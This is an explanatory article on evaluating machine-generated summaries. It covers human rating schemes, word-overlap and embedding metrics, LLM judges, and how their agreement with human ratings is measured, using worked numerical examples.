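# Evaluating generated summaries with automated metrics, LLM judges and human ratings

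## What is judged in a summary, and three ways to judge it

Automatic summarisation software produces a short text that keeps the most important content of a longer one. People who build or buy this software need to know whether its summaries are good, and whether a new version does better than the old one. They have three ways of finding out. An automated metric is a fixed formula or a small trained model that computes a score. An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) given written instructions to rate summaries or choose between them. Human raters read the summaries and score them. Below, the source is the document being summarised, the candidate summary is the generated text under evaluation, and a reference summary is a text, usually written by a person, that a candidate can be compared with.

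### Why there is no single right summary

What belongs in a summary depends on who will read it and why. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) measured how far people agree when they aren't told the summary's purpose. Five people summarized each of 100 news articles, which averaged about 17 sentences, and marked the sentences they had used. On average, 5.4 sentences per article were marked by at least one person, only 0.63 by three or more, and 0.03 by all five, which is about three sentences across all 100 articles. When the researchers supplied three questions that the summary had to answer, agreement rose, but only to 1.39 sentences for three or more people and 0.25 for all five.

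One of the articles reported that the old illuminated letters from Yankee Stadium had failed to sell at auction. Two people summarised it freely, and both led with the failed sale. One then mentioned that the auction house was also selling Mets memorabilia, while the other gave the minimum estimate and the owner's age, and neither choice is a mistake.

In her 1998 essay *Automatic summarising*, Karen Spärck Jones regarded comparison with a human summary as a rough, preliminary test, because a summary's purpose determines what it should contain. Later measurements support her view. *References Matter* (2025) scored human summaries against other people's summaries of the same document, as if a machine had written them. On ROUGE-L, a word-overlap score from 0 to 100, the human summaries averaged between 25 and 29 in three collections. A low score against a reference can therefore mean that a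 summary is bad, or only that its writer chose different words and facts.

### Four quality dimensions

Evaluators usually judge several qualities of a summary separately. In *SummEval*, Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues (2020) asked raters to give separate scores from 1 to 5 for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance, and many later researchers have reused these four dimensions. Several of their examples concern a guard who slipped on a manhole cover outside Buckingham Palace. The scores below are averages from three expert raters.

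Coherence is the quality of the sentences taken together. A coherent summary builds "from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information about a topic". One system's summary opened with the tourist who had filmed the guard and continued with "he lost his footing", so the tourist seems to be the one who fell. The experts gave this summary 2.7 for coherence.

Factual consistency means that the source supports everything in the summary. The same summary describes the incident as "caught on a manhole cover" and scored 2.0. Even a correct fact is inconsistent if the writer adds it from general knowledge and the source doesn't support it.

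Fluency is the quality of the individual sentences, including their grammar and formatting. A different system wrote that the incident was "caught on camera camera camera". Its summary got 1.7 for fluency because of the repetition, but the maximum 5.0 for factual consistency because nothing in it is false.

Relevance is how well a summary selects important content. Raters also take points off for repetition and padding. The clearest failure is a reference summary in the dataset, about the footballer Radamel Falcao, which scored 2.3 for relevance. It ends by inviting the reader to click for more Manchester United news.

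Studies use different names for the qualities they judge. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) had raters score informativeness (close to relevance), faithfulness (factual consistency), coherence and conciseness. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) used a hospital questionnaire of nine attributes, including whether a summary of a patient's records cites its sources and whether it contains stigmatising language.

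Separate scores matter because a summary can be better on one dimension and worse on another. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues had raters compare human summaries with those of five current models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The human summaries scored 0.17 to 0.51 points higher on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on coherence. A rater who gives one overall verdict has to weigh polish against content without stating how, and two raters who see the same strengths and weaknesses can prefer opposite summaries.

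### The three signals

Most automated metrics use reference-based scoring, which returns a number for the similarity between a candidate summary and one or more reference summaries. ROUGE, which counts shared words and word sequences, remains the standard, and the survey in *References Matter* found it in 79% of recent summarisation papers. The computation takes very little time, but people have to write the references, so many researchers have instead collected existing texts. The references in the news collection behind SummEval were assembled from the bullet points that accompanied each article. Experts gave them 3.26 for coherence, against 4.16 for copying the first three sentences of the article. Other metrics use reference-free scoring, which needs only the source and the candidate. SummaQA, for example, blanks out names in the source and checks whether a question-answering model can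 restore them using the summary.

An LLM judge receives instructions, a definition of what to rate, the source and the candidate summary. It returns a score for each dimension or a ranking of several candidates, and can add a written reason. About two thirds of the LLM judges in the same survey worked without a reference, so they can be used on new tasks that have no references yet. Croxford and colleagues measured the time and cost of LLM judging on summaries of hospital records. Their best judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, received the same notes, summary and scoring rules as the physician raters. It took 22 seconds and cost about 5 cents per evaluation.

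Human raters read the same material and give the same kind of scores, but far more slowly. The physicians needed about ten minutes per summary, so a thousand summaries would take one physician about 167 hours. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) puts the time for rating 100 summaries per model at up to several weeks. Much of the effort goes into having several people rate each summary and finding suitable raters. Fabbri and colleagues collected eight ratings for each of 1,600 summaries, five from crowd workers paid an average of $12 an hour and three from experts. In the 2026 study by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 787 people attempted the qualification test and 167 passed.

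### A worked example

A football story adapted from a figure in *G-EVAL* (Liu, Iter and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a method of having an LLM fill in a rating form, shows how the signals can conflict. According to the source article, Tottenham brought on the midfielder Andros Townsend with only seven minutes left against Burnley, and this restarted a row between him and the television pundit Paul Merson. The reference and both candidates below are invented.

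| Text | Wording | Does the source support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | Andros Townsend was brought on with only seven minutes remaining against Burnley | Yes |
| Candidate A | Paul Merson was brought on with only seven minutes remaining against Burnley | No |
| Candidate B | Townsend came off the bench late against Burnley | Yes |

Candidate A shares ten of its twelve words with the reference. Candidate B shares three of its eight ("Townsend", "against" and "Burnley"). Any method that only counts shared words will score A well above B, although A names the wrong man. A reader who has the article would mark A down heavily for factual consistency but might still give it full marks for fluency.

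The example also shows a problem with judging relevance against a reference. The row with Merson is the news in the article, but the reference leaves it out. A candidate that reported the row would get no credit for it when compared with this reference, and the extra words could even lower its score. A reference-free method compares each candidate with the article instead, so it can at least detect that both omit the row.

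### What a correlation with human ratings means

Researchers usually test a metric or an LLM judge by comparing its scores with human ratings of the same summaries. Such a test of an evaluation method is called a meta-evaluation. The result is usually a rank correlation, which measures how similarly two lists order the same items. It is 1 when the orders are identical, around 0 when they are unrelated, and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

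Suppose that people and an LLM judge each rank five summaries, P to T, from best (1) to worst (5).

| Summary | Rank from people | Rank from judge | Difference, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Q | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| R | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| S | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| T | 5 | 5 | 0 |

Spearman's coefficient (ρ) is based on how far each item's rank differs between the two rankings. Without ties, the formula for n items is 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² − 1)). The squared differences here add up to 10, so ρ = 1 − 60/120 = 0.5. Kendall's coefficient (τ) is the number of pairs ordered the same way in both rankings minus the number ordered differently, divided by the total number of pairs. Five items form ten pairs. The people and the judge agree on the order of seven and disagree on three (P and R, Q and R, and Q and S), so τ = (7 − 3)/10 = 0.4. Because the two coefficients can differ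 for the same rankings, a Spearman value from one paper is not comparable with a Kendall value from another.

These invented rankings come close to a real result. With GPT-4 as the judge, Liu, Iter and colleagues reported an average Spearman correlation of 0.514 and a Kendall correlation of 0.418 with the SummEval ratings, higher than any earlier method they tested. A value near 0.5 means that the judge's order contains real information about what people prefer. Leaving ties aside, a Kendall correlation of 0.4 means that the judge picks the same summary as people in about seven pairs out of ten, compared with five by chance.

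Rank correlation with human ratings guarantees little about any single case. In the table, R is ranked first by the judge but only third by people. Rank correlation also doesn't show whether the scores are at the right level. A judge that rates every summary exactly one point too high has a perfect rank correlation, but anyone who uses its scores to decide whether summaries are good enough to publish will let too many through.

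The correlation also depends on how much the systems being compared differ in quality. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, pointed out that meta-evaluations mix strong and weak systems, which makes many pairs easy to order. Researchers mostly compare a new system with a slightly older one, and the average improvement in the papers they surveyed was 0.5 points of ROUGE-1, the variant that counts single words. For pairs of systems less than 0.5 points apart, ranking by ROUGE-1 had almost no relation to ranking by human ratings. Small samples also make the correlation uncertain. For ROUGE-2, which counts word pairs, their 95% confidence interval for the correlation on SummEval ran from −0.09 to 0.84, a range that includes both no correlation and a strong one.

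The correlation also depends on which items the researchers rank. For a summary-level correlation, they compare different summaries of the same source, then average over sources. For a system-level correlation, they compare whole systems by their average scores. Fabbri and colleagues report a system-level Kendall correlation of 0.53 for ROUGE-1 on factual consistency in SummEval, while Liu, Iter and colleagues report a summary-level correlation of 0.13 on the same dataset. The number of references per article may explain part of the gap. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2024) counted twelve commonly used combinations of grouping and correlation coefficient. On SummEval, no two of the twelve gave the same ranking of the metrics.

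With correlations of this size, the three signals will often conflict. For Candidate A, a glance at the source is enough to resolve the conflict, but most cases are harder. *LLM-ReSum* (2026) compared 14 automated metrics on seven datasets and found no conventional metric that matched human ratings reliably across subject areas and document lengths. Human ratings do not always agree with each other either. The raters of Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues ranked human summaries above those of each of the five models in 66 to 90% of comparisons, whereas the three raters in *References Matter* mostly gave summaries by somewhat older models higher scores than human ones. The two studies used different documents, models and raters. Which signal to believe may therefore depend on the quality dimension, the kind of document and the people who did the rating.

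## Human ratings, and how agreement with them is measured

Correlation with human ratings depends on how people rated the summaries. They may score each summary on a scale, choose between summaries, or check which facts a summary contains, and these methods can rank the same systems differently.

### Scales, preferences and content units

Scoring each quality dimension from 1 to 5 shows what is wrong with a summary and how serious the problem is, but raters use the numbers differently, and one person's 3 may be another's 4. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences from quality with the many-facet Rasch model, a statistical model from educational testing. In this model, the log-odds that a summary gets a score of c + 1 instead of c equal θ − ρ − δ − s, where θ is the quality of the summary, ρ the severity of the rater,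 δ the difficulty of scoring high on that dimension, and s the difficulty of the step from c to c + 1. A strict rater has a high ρ, so their strictness doesn't lower the estimated quality of the summaries they score.

For a pairwise preference, a rater reads two summaries of the same source and picks the better one or declares a tie. The rater's strictness no longer matters, because the rater only compares the summaries with each other. But the result doesn't show whether both summaries are good or both are bad, and the number of comparisons grows quickly, with 16 systems forming 120 pairs for every article. Ranking several summaries at once takes less effort, since a ranking of six summaries gives 15 pairwise preferences. Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues collected both an overall ranking and scores on four dimensions.

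Counting content units takes more preparation but depends less on the rater's taste. Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau introduced the idea in 2004 as the Pyramid method, which Zhang and Bansal (2021) describe in *Finding a Balanced Degree of Automation for Summary Evaluation*. Several people write reference summaries of the same source. Assessors split these into content units, each with a single fact, and merge units that have the same meaning. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. The assessors then check which units appear in the candidate summary. Its score is the total weight of those units, divided by the highest total possible for a summary with the same number of units. For example, if the references yield four units with weights 4, 3, 2 and 1, a candidate with the units weighted 4 and 1 scores (4 + 1)/(4 + 3) ≈ 0.71.

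LitePyramid, a 2019 simplification, drops the merging and weighting. Crowd workers check a fixed number of sampled units, and the score is the share they find in the candidate. The method also works with a single reference. *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (Bhandari, Gour and colleagues, 2020) adapted it to news articles with one reference each, but used all the units instead of a sample, up to 16 per reference.

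One of their references covers Bayern Munich's 6–1 win over Porto and contains 13 units. A summary by BART, a 2019 model, got credit for seven of them, including the match score, the day and Thomas Müller's 27th Champions League goal, so it scored 7/13 = 0.54. It missed the manager's name and the aggregate score, and got no credit for naming the stadium, which the reference doesn't mention. Even yes-or-no decisions leave some room for interpretation. The workers gave credit for the unit saying that Bayern progressed in the competition, although the summary reports only the win.

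Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, split references into even smaller "atomic" content units. This method favors long summaries because the score counts facts and never deducts for padding. If a summary was longer than the reference, they therefore multiplied its score by exp((1 − L)/a), where L is the summary's length divided by the reference's length. They chose the constant a so that the scores no longer correlated with length. Before the adjustment, summaries by the system GSum, which averaged 78 words, scored 44.5, while those by GLOBAL, which averaged 56 words, scored 36.4. After the adjustment, the scores were 34.9 and 34.1.

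The same study compared rating methods. Workers from one pool rated 12 systems' summaries of 100 news articles. They checked content units and gave 1–5 scores for similarity to the reference, for coverage of the source, and for how good the summary seemed without the source. When the researchers averaged the scores by system, the coverage scores had a correlation of 0.93 with the ratings from people who hadn't seen the source, 0.88 with summary length, and −0.09 with the length-adjusted content-unit scores. Workers asked to check a summary against the article seem to have scored mostly how full and readable it looked.

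In a smaller comparison of four systems, GPT-3 ranked first for coverage of the source and last on content units. Both rankings can be valid, because content units are taken from the reference summaries. GPT-3 was not trained on this dataset's references, so its summaries were less likely to include the same facts. A reference-based metric that agrees with content-unit scores may therefore disagree with readers who never see the reference.

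### Krippendorff's alpha

Human ratings are a useful standard only if raters agree with each other to some extent. The usual measure of this agreement is Krippendorff's alpha, which works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. The formula is α = 1 − D₁/D₂. For scores on a scale, D₁ is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same summary, and D₂ is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the dataset. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and around 0 when two ratings of the same summary differ, on average, as much as two ratings picked at random.

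Suppose two raters give four summaries the scores (5, 4), (4, 4), (2, 1) and (2, 2). The squared differences are 1, 0, 1 and 0, so their mean is D₁ = 0.5. The average squared difference over all pairs of the eight ratings is 4, so α = 1 − 0.5/4 = 0.875.

Now suppose all four summaries are good, and the scores are 5 and 4, 4 and 4, 5 and 4, and 5 and 5. The raters differ as much as before, but D₂ is only 0.57 because all the scores are close together, so alpha falls to 0.125. A low alpha can therefore mean that the raters were careless, or only that the summaries were about equally good. The second explanation becomes more likely as systems improve.

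### SummEval

Many tests of metrics and LLM judges use the ratings in SummEval. To build it, Fabbri and colleagues drew 100 news articles at random from the CNN/DailyMail test set and collected summaries of every article from 16 systems, 1,600 summaries in all. Five crowd workers and three experts scored every summary on the four quality dimensions. Raters saw the summaries in random order in groups of five, and each group included the reference summary as a common point of comparison.

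The crowd workers came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, and had to have completed at least 10,000 approved tasks with an approval rate of 97%. Two of the three experts had written academic papers on summarisation, and the third had written a senior thesis on it.

The experts worked in two rounds. In the first, their alpha was 0.41, lower than the crowd workers' 0.49, and Fabbri and colleagues considered both values too low. In the second, the experts reviewed scores that were more than two points apart and could see what the others had given, and alpha rose to 0.71. They corrected obvious mistakes in this round, but Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that they may also have moved their scores closer together because they could see each other's. Three new experts working independently would probably agree less. Even after the second round, the experts disagreed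 most about coherence and relevance.

The average expert and crowd scores for the same summaries were almost uncorrelated. The crowd workers tended to give similar scores on all four dimensions, as if each score reflected a general impression. For the summary with "camera camera camera", the experts' scores for factual consistency and fluency differed by 3.3 points, while the crowd workers' scores differed by only 0.4. A well-written, accurate summary of the same story got 5.0 on every dimension from the experts and between 3.4 and 3.8 from the crowd. The crowd workers' alpha did not reveal this problem, because they agreed with each other slightly more than the experts initially did.

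An LLM judge's measured agreement with human ratings depends on which people did the rating. Cong and colleagues had 17 small and medium-sized open-weight models rate the SummEval summaries, then used the Rasch model to produce two estimates of quality, one from the models' scores and one from the human ratings. For the seven largest models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the Spearman correlation between the two estimates was 0.41 when the human estimate used all eight raters and 0.69 when it used only the three experts.

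The summarization systems in SummEval date from 2017 to 2019. Some made crude errors that a judge can detect easily, such as repeating words. On factual consistency, most systems averaged above 4.8 out of 5, which leaves little difference between them for a judge to detect. Good results on SummEval therefore do not show that a judge can find the subtler faults of current models.

### Newer rated datasets

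Several research groups have since collected ratings of summaries from newer systems or of other kinds of documents. These datasets include REALSumm, by Bhandari and colleagues, and RoSE, by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues. For *OpinSummEval* (2023), Shen and Wan had two people rate summaries, some of them by GPT-3.5, of customer reviews from Yelp. Instead of the usual dimensions, the raters scored ones that suit reviews, such as whether a summary reflects the main sentiment about each aspect of a business.

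| Dataset | Sources | Systems | Method | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (2020) | 100 news articles | 16 | 1–5 scales | α = 0.49 (crowd), 0.71 (experts, second round) |
| REALSumm (2020) | 100 news articles | 25 | Content units | α = 0.66 |
| RoSE (2022) | 2,500 news articles and chats | 28 | Atomic content units | α = 0.76 |
| OpinSummEval (2023) | 100 sets of eight reviews | 14 | 1–5 scales | κ = 0.78 to 0.91 |

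Content units produce higher agreement among crowd workers than scales do. In the comparison of rating methods by Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, alpha for scale ratings was only 0.22 for coverage of the source and 0.27 for similarity to the reference, although the workers came from the same pool. For each document in REALSumm, Bhandari and colleagues discarded the ratings of the worker who most often disagreed with the majority. This left 7,742 of 10,000 ratings and by itself raises alpha. Shen and Wan report Cohen's kappa (κ), a different coefficient for two raters, so their figures are not directly comparable with the others.

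New ratings can overturn old conclusions about metrics. MoverScore, which compares the meanings of words, was among the best metrics on collections from 2008 and 2009, but it did significantly worse than ROUGE-2 on REALSumm. Results from SummEval could also fail to hold when researchers repeat the tests on summaries by current models.

Other datasets are more specialised. Zhang and Bansal rated ten systems' summaries of 100 articles from XSum, a news collection with one-sentence references. In *Extractive is not Faithful*, Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022) also collected ratings of 1,600 summaries by 16 systems, but this dataset is separate from SummEval. Its summaries consist of passages copied from the source, and the raters marked misleading summaries instead of giving scores. *LLM-ReSum* added PatentSumEval in 2026, with 180 expert-rated summaries. The 2026 ratings by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues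 cover current models.

Even so, Cong and colleagues chose SummEval for their 2026 study. They needed repeated ratings on several dimensions and a record of which rater gave each score, and very few public datasets have both.

### Summary-level and system-level correlation

Suppose J systems have each summarised the same n documents. Let x(i, j) be the metric's score for the summary of document i by system j, and z(i, j) the human score. Bhandari and colleagues define the two kinds of correlation as follows.

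Summary-level correlation = (1/n) × the sum over all documents i of corr([x(i, 1), …, x(i, J)], [z(i, 1), …, z(i, J)])

System-level correlation = corr([x̄(1), …, x̄(J)], [z̄(1), …, z̄(J)]), where x̄(j) and z̄(j) are the averages of system j's scores over all n documents

"Corr" can be any correlation coefficient. The first formula correlates and then averages, while the second averages and then correlates.

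The simple version of Kendall's τ from the previous section doesn't work well here because 1–5 scores produce many ties. Deutsch and colleagues used the variant τ-b:

τ-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + T) × (P + Q + U))

P is the number of pairs that the metric's scores and the human scores put in the same order, and Q is the number they put in opposite orders. T is the number of pairs tied only in the metric's scores, and U is the number tied only in the human scores.

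For example, an LLM judge might give three of five summaries a 4 and the other two a 3, while people rank all five without ties. The 4s form three tied pairs and the 3s form one, so T = 4 and U = 0. If the judge gets five of the remaining six pairs right, τ-b = (5 − 1)/√(10 × 6) = 0.52. The simple version would be 4/10 = 0.4, so the correction raises the result for a judge that left four of the ten pairs unordered. If people give every summary of an article the same score, the denominator is 0 and the correlation for that article is undefined. This can easily happen with the factual consistency ratings in SummEval.

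A metric can rank systems perfectly and still be useless for comparing individual summaries. The table below gives a metric's scores for an invented example in which people prefer system A's summary to B's, and B's to C's, for each of four articles.

| Article | A | B | C | Metric's order | τ with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 30 | A, C, B | 0.33 |
| 2 | 40 | 50 | 20 | B, A, C | 0.33 |
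| 3 | 45 | 25 | 50 | C, A, B | −0.33 |
| 4 | 25 | 45 | 30 | B, C, A | −0.33 |
| Average score | 42.5 | 35 | 32.5 | A, B, C | 1 |

The system-level correlation is 1, because the average scores are in the right order. The summary-level correlation is 0, the average of the first four values of τ. The metric orders six of the twelve pairs of summaries correctly, no better than chance. Its errors on single articles are large but mostly cancel out in the averages.

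Real metrics show a similar gap. On the news articles in RoSE, the question-answering metric SummaQA had a Kendall correlation with the content-unit scores of 0.73 at the system level and 0.12 at the summary level. For G-Eval with GPT-4, the values were 0.78 and 0.27. On REALSumm, however, Bhandari and colleagues found that most metrics were better at comparing summaries than systems when the summaries consisted of sentences copied from the source.

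A team deciding which of two systems to deploy needs a metric that correlates well with human ratings at the system level. Summary-level correlation matters more when software has to pick the best of several summaries of one document.

### Easy pairs and close systems

System-level correlations are uncertain because they depend on which articles people happened to rate. To measure this uncertainty, Deutsch and colleagues repeatedly drew new samples, with replacement, from the rated articles and recalculated the correlation each time. This produced the very wide interval for ROUGE-2 on SummEval. When they computed the metrics' scores on all 11,490 test articles in CNN/DailyMail instead of the 100 that people had rated, the intervals became 51% narrower on average on SummEval, but only 16% narrower on REALSumm. The remaining uncertainty is harder to reduce because people would have to rate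 more summaries or rate them more consistently. When Deutsch and colleagues ranked the systems by human scores on two random samples of 100 articles, the two rankings had a correlation of only about 0.8 to 0.85.

Easy pairs of systems can also inflate the correlation. Suppose 96 of SummEval's 120 pairs are widely separated in quality and a metric orders them all correctly, but it does no better than chance on the other 24, getting half of them right. It then has 108 pairs right and 12 wrong, so τ = (108 − 12)/120 = 0.8. Despite this high correlation, the metric can't show whether a small improvement is real.

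Deutsch and colleagues found that ROUGE-1 correlates much less with human ratings when the systems being compared have similar scores. Over all pairs of systems, the correlation was 0.45 on SummEval and 0.73 on REALSumm. For pairs whose scores differed by at most 0.5 points, a typical published gain, it was 0.08 and 0.0. BERTScore, which compares meanings instead of exact words, did better on SummEval, but its correlation also fell, from 0.77 over all pairs to 0.42 over the closest fifth. These are rough estimates, since a fifth of SummEval's pairs is only 24.

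LLM judges also have difficulty separating systems of similar quality. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are Not Yet Human-Level Evaluators for Abstractive Summarization*, had ChatGPT score the summaries of 12 SummEval systems, which form 66 pairs. Averaged over the four quality dimensions, ChatGPT picked the same system as the experts in 88.6% of all pairs, but in only seven of the 11 closest pairs (63.6%), where random guessing would match five or six on average. GPT-4 was no better, with 85% and 61%. Asking ChatGPT to choose directly between two summaries didn't improve its results on the close pairs.

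Shen and colleagues also found that ChatGPT's scores for factual consistency and fluency agreed less with the experts' scores for better summarization systems. The effect that lowers alpha may be part of the reason. If nearly all of a system's summaries deserve a 5, there is little variation for a judge to match.

RoSE provides a second test, in which Liu, Fabbri and colleagues divided 66 pairs of systems into six equal groups by the gap in their content-unit scores. G-Eval with GPT-4 ordered every pair correctly in the three groups with the largest gaps. Of the 11 closest pairs, it ordered six correctly and five incorrectly, a correlation of 0.09, the same as ROUGE-1's.

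Both tests used models from 2023, and current judges may be better at separating close summarisation systems, but later studies of other tasks still find large errors. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024) reports a Kendall correlation between an LLM's and people's rankings of search systems of 0.89 overall but 0.51 among the top 20. The system the LLM ranked first was fifth in the human ranking. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) warns that adding more systems of varying quality can raise such a correlation even if the judge can't separate the best ones.

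*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five LLM judges with human votes on the responses of nine AI systems, which form 36 pairs. Two judges disagreed with the human ordering on two pairs each, two others on six each, and the fifth on 15. The low-cost models Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed with people better than the larger Opus and Sonnet, so a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge. Four of the five judges ranked the systems fairly well, but the median agreement on individual votes was a kappa of only 0.22.

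Human raters also have trouble telling similar systems apart. Liu, Fabbri and colleagues calculated statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real difference. Human evaluations of summaries typically cover 50 to 100 documents. With samples of that size, power reached the usual target of 80% only when the systems were more than 5 points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, the share of the reference's words that a summary contains. For gaps of 1 to 2 points, power was about 20% with 100 documents and 50% with 500. Noisy ratings increase the number of documents needed, and therefore the cost. Some apparent errors by metrics and LLM judges on the closest pairs may therefore be errors in the human ranking.

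## Automated metrics: word overlap, embeddings and trained checkers

Human ratings are too slow and expensive to repeat after every change to a summarisation system, so developers usually compute an automated metric instead. The oldest metrics count the words a generated summary shares with a reference summary. Later ones use a language model to compare meanings, calculate how probable the summary's wording is, or answer yes-or-no questions about its quality.

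### ROUGE

ROUGE-N counts the n-grams (sequences of n consecutive words) that a candidate summary shares with a reference summary. ROUGE-1 uses single words and ROUGE-2 uses word pairs. Let m be the number of shared n-grams, c the number in the candidate and r the number in the reference. Each n-gram in the reference can match only once, so if the candidate contains "camera" three times and the reference contains it once, that counts as one match.

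Precision = m/c

Recall = m/r

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2m/(c + r)

Words in the candidate that the reference lacks lower precision, and reference words that the candidate leaves out lower recall. ROUGE-L uses the same formulas, but c and r are the lengths of the two texts in words, and m is the length of their longest common subsequence. This is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between.

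In the Townsend example, the reference has 12 words and 11 word pairs. Candidate A, which names the wrong man, also has 12 words and 11 pairs, and it shares ten words and nine pairs with the reference. Its ROUGE-1 F1 is 2 × 10/(12 + 12) = 0.83 and its ROUGE-2 F1 is 2 × 9/(11 + 11) = 0.82. Candidate B, which is true, has eight words and seven pairs. It shares three words and one pair ("against Burnley") with the reference, so its scores are 2 × 3/(8 + 12) = 0.30 and 2 × 1/(7 + 11) = 0.11. The table adds a third candidate, C, which is also true and uses almost the same words as the reference in a different order.

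| Candidate | True? | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Paul Merson was brought on with only seven minutes remaining against Burnley | No | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| B: Townsend came off the bench late against Burnley | Yes | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| C: Against Burnley, Townsend was brought on with only seven minutes remaining | Yes | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.78 |

C shares 11 words with the reference, but only nine of them are in the same order, so it scores lower on ROUGE-L than the false candidate A.

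ROUGE needs at least one reference. If there are several, the software takes either the highest score or the average, and scores from different settings are not comparable. ROUGE doesn't count synonyms as matches, and a wrong name or a missing "not" lowers the score no more than any other mismatched word. ROUGE also doesn't use the source, so it can't detect an error that appears in both the candidate and the reference.

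### BERTScore

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which two older overlap metrics prefer the wrong sentence. For the reference "people like foreign cars", they score "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", which is closer in meaning. The BERTScore metric compares embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a language model such as BERT uses to represent a token (a word or part of a word), and the numbers depend on the surrounding words. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their embeddings, which is close to 1 for tokens with similar meanings and uses.

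BERTScore pairs each token with the most similar token in the other text, and several tokens may be paired with the same one. If the reference has k tokens and the candidate has l,

Recall = (1/k) × the sum, over all reference tokens, of the similarity to the closest candidate token

Precision = (1/l) × the sum, over all candidate tokens, of the similarity to the closest reference token

F1 combines the two as in ROUGE. An optional weighting makes rare words count more than common ones.

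Because the metric matches every token to another, a summary with a wrong name can still score high. Take the reference "Townsend played briefly" and two candidates, "Merson played briefly" and "Townsend appeared briefly". Suppose identical words have a similarity of 0.95, and the pairs "Townsend"/"Merson" and "played"/"appeared" each have a similarity of 0.75. Both candidates then have a recall of (0.95 + 0.95 + 0.75)/3 = 0.88, although the one naming Merson is false. Real embeddings will give other numbers, but two footballers' names in the same position can easily be as similar as two verbs.

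The scores are also hard to interpret, because even unrelated sentences score fairly high. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues therefore averaged the scores of a million random sentence pairs to get a baseline b, and rescaled each score to (score − b)/(1 − b). With a baseline of 0.85, for example, a raw score of 0.90 becomes 0.33. Rescaling spreads the scores out but doesn't change their ranking.

BERTScore needs a reference and a pretrained model, but no human ratings. Its developers tested it on 363 machine translation and image captioning systems, where the candidate and the reference should have the same meaning. Two good summaries of one article can contain different facts, but BERTScore is lower when a summary's facts differ from the reference's. On SummEval, its summary-level Spearman correlation with human ratings of coherence was 0.28, compared with 0.17 for ROUGE-1. For factual consistency,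 it was 0.11, lower than ROUGE-1's 0.16.

### BARTScore

BARTScore measures how probable a text is according to BART, a language model that reads one text and generates another. Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, argued that if a summary is good, such a model should be likely to generate it from the source. The model reads the source, and the software looks up the probability of each token in the candidate, given the source and the candidate's earlier tokens. *Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (2022) gives the formula as an average over the N tokens of the candidate:

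BARTScore = (1/N) × the sum of log p(token t | earlier tokens, source)

The score is at most 0, and higher is better. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, it is (−0.69 − 1.39 − 2.08)/3 = −1.39.

Replacing the source with a reference turns BARTScore into a reference-based metric. Precision is then the probability of the candidate given the reference, recall is the probability of the reference given the candidate, and the F score is the average of the two. Yuan and colleagues used the source-based version for coherence, fluency and factual consistency, and the recall version for content units.

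BARTScore needs no human ratings, but it works better on news if its underlying model has been trained to summarise news. Training the model on CNN/DailyMail raised BARTScore's correlation with the coherence ratings in SummEval from 0.32 to 0.45.

Averaging token log-probabilities can hide a serious error. Suppose a summary has 40 tokens, of which 39 have a probability of 0.5 and one, a wrong name, has a probability of 0.001. Its score is −0.85. An accurate summary whose tokens all have a probability of 0.4 scores −0.92, so the summary with the wrong name scores higher. An unusual but correct phrase lowers the score, as an error does. Yuan and colleagues found that BARTScore ranked systems that copy sentences from the source less accurately than systems that write their own.

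### UniEval

The metrics above return a number that doesn't correspond to any one quality dimension. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation*, built UniEval to give a separate score for each. UniEval is a version of the language model T5 that answers yes-or-no questions such as "Is this a coherent summary to the document?" The score comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

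Score = P("Yes") / (P("Yes") + P("No"))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" a probability of 0.2, the score is 0.75. For fluency and factual consistency, UniEval scores each sentence and averages the results.

Human ratings were too expensive to collect in the numbers needed for training, so Zhong and colleagues made their own examples, 30,000 for each dimension. Half were good summaries, for which they used existing references. They produced the other half by damaging good summaries:

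- For coherence, they replaced one sentence with a sentence from a similar summary.
- For relevance, they replaced several sentences in this way.
- For factual consistency, they changed names or numbers, swapped words for their opposites, or cut parts of sentences.
- For fluency, they repeated, deleted or shuffled a stretch of words.

UniEval was first trained on about 185,000 other yes-or-no questions, such as whether one statement follows from another. Without this first stage, its average correlation with the SummEval ratings was 0.42 instead of 0.47. BARTScore's was 0.39 and ROUGE-1's was 0.19.

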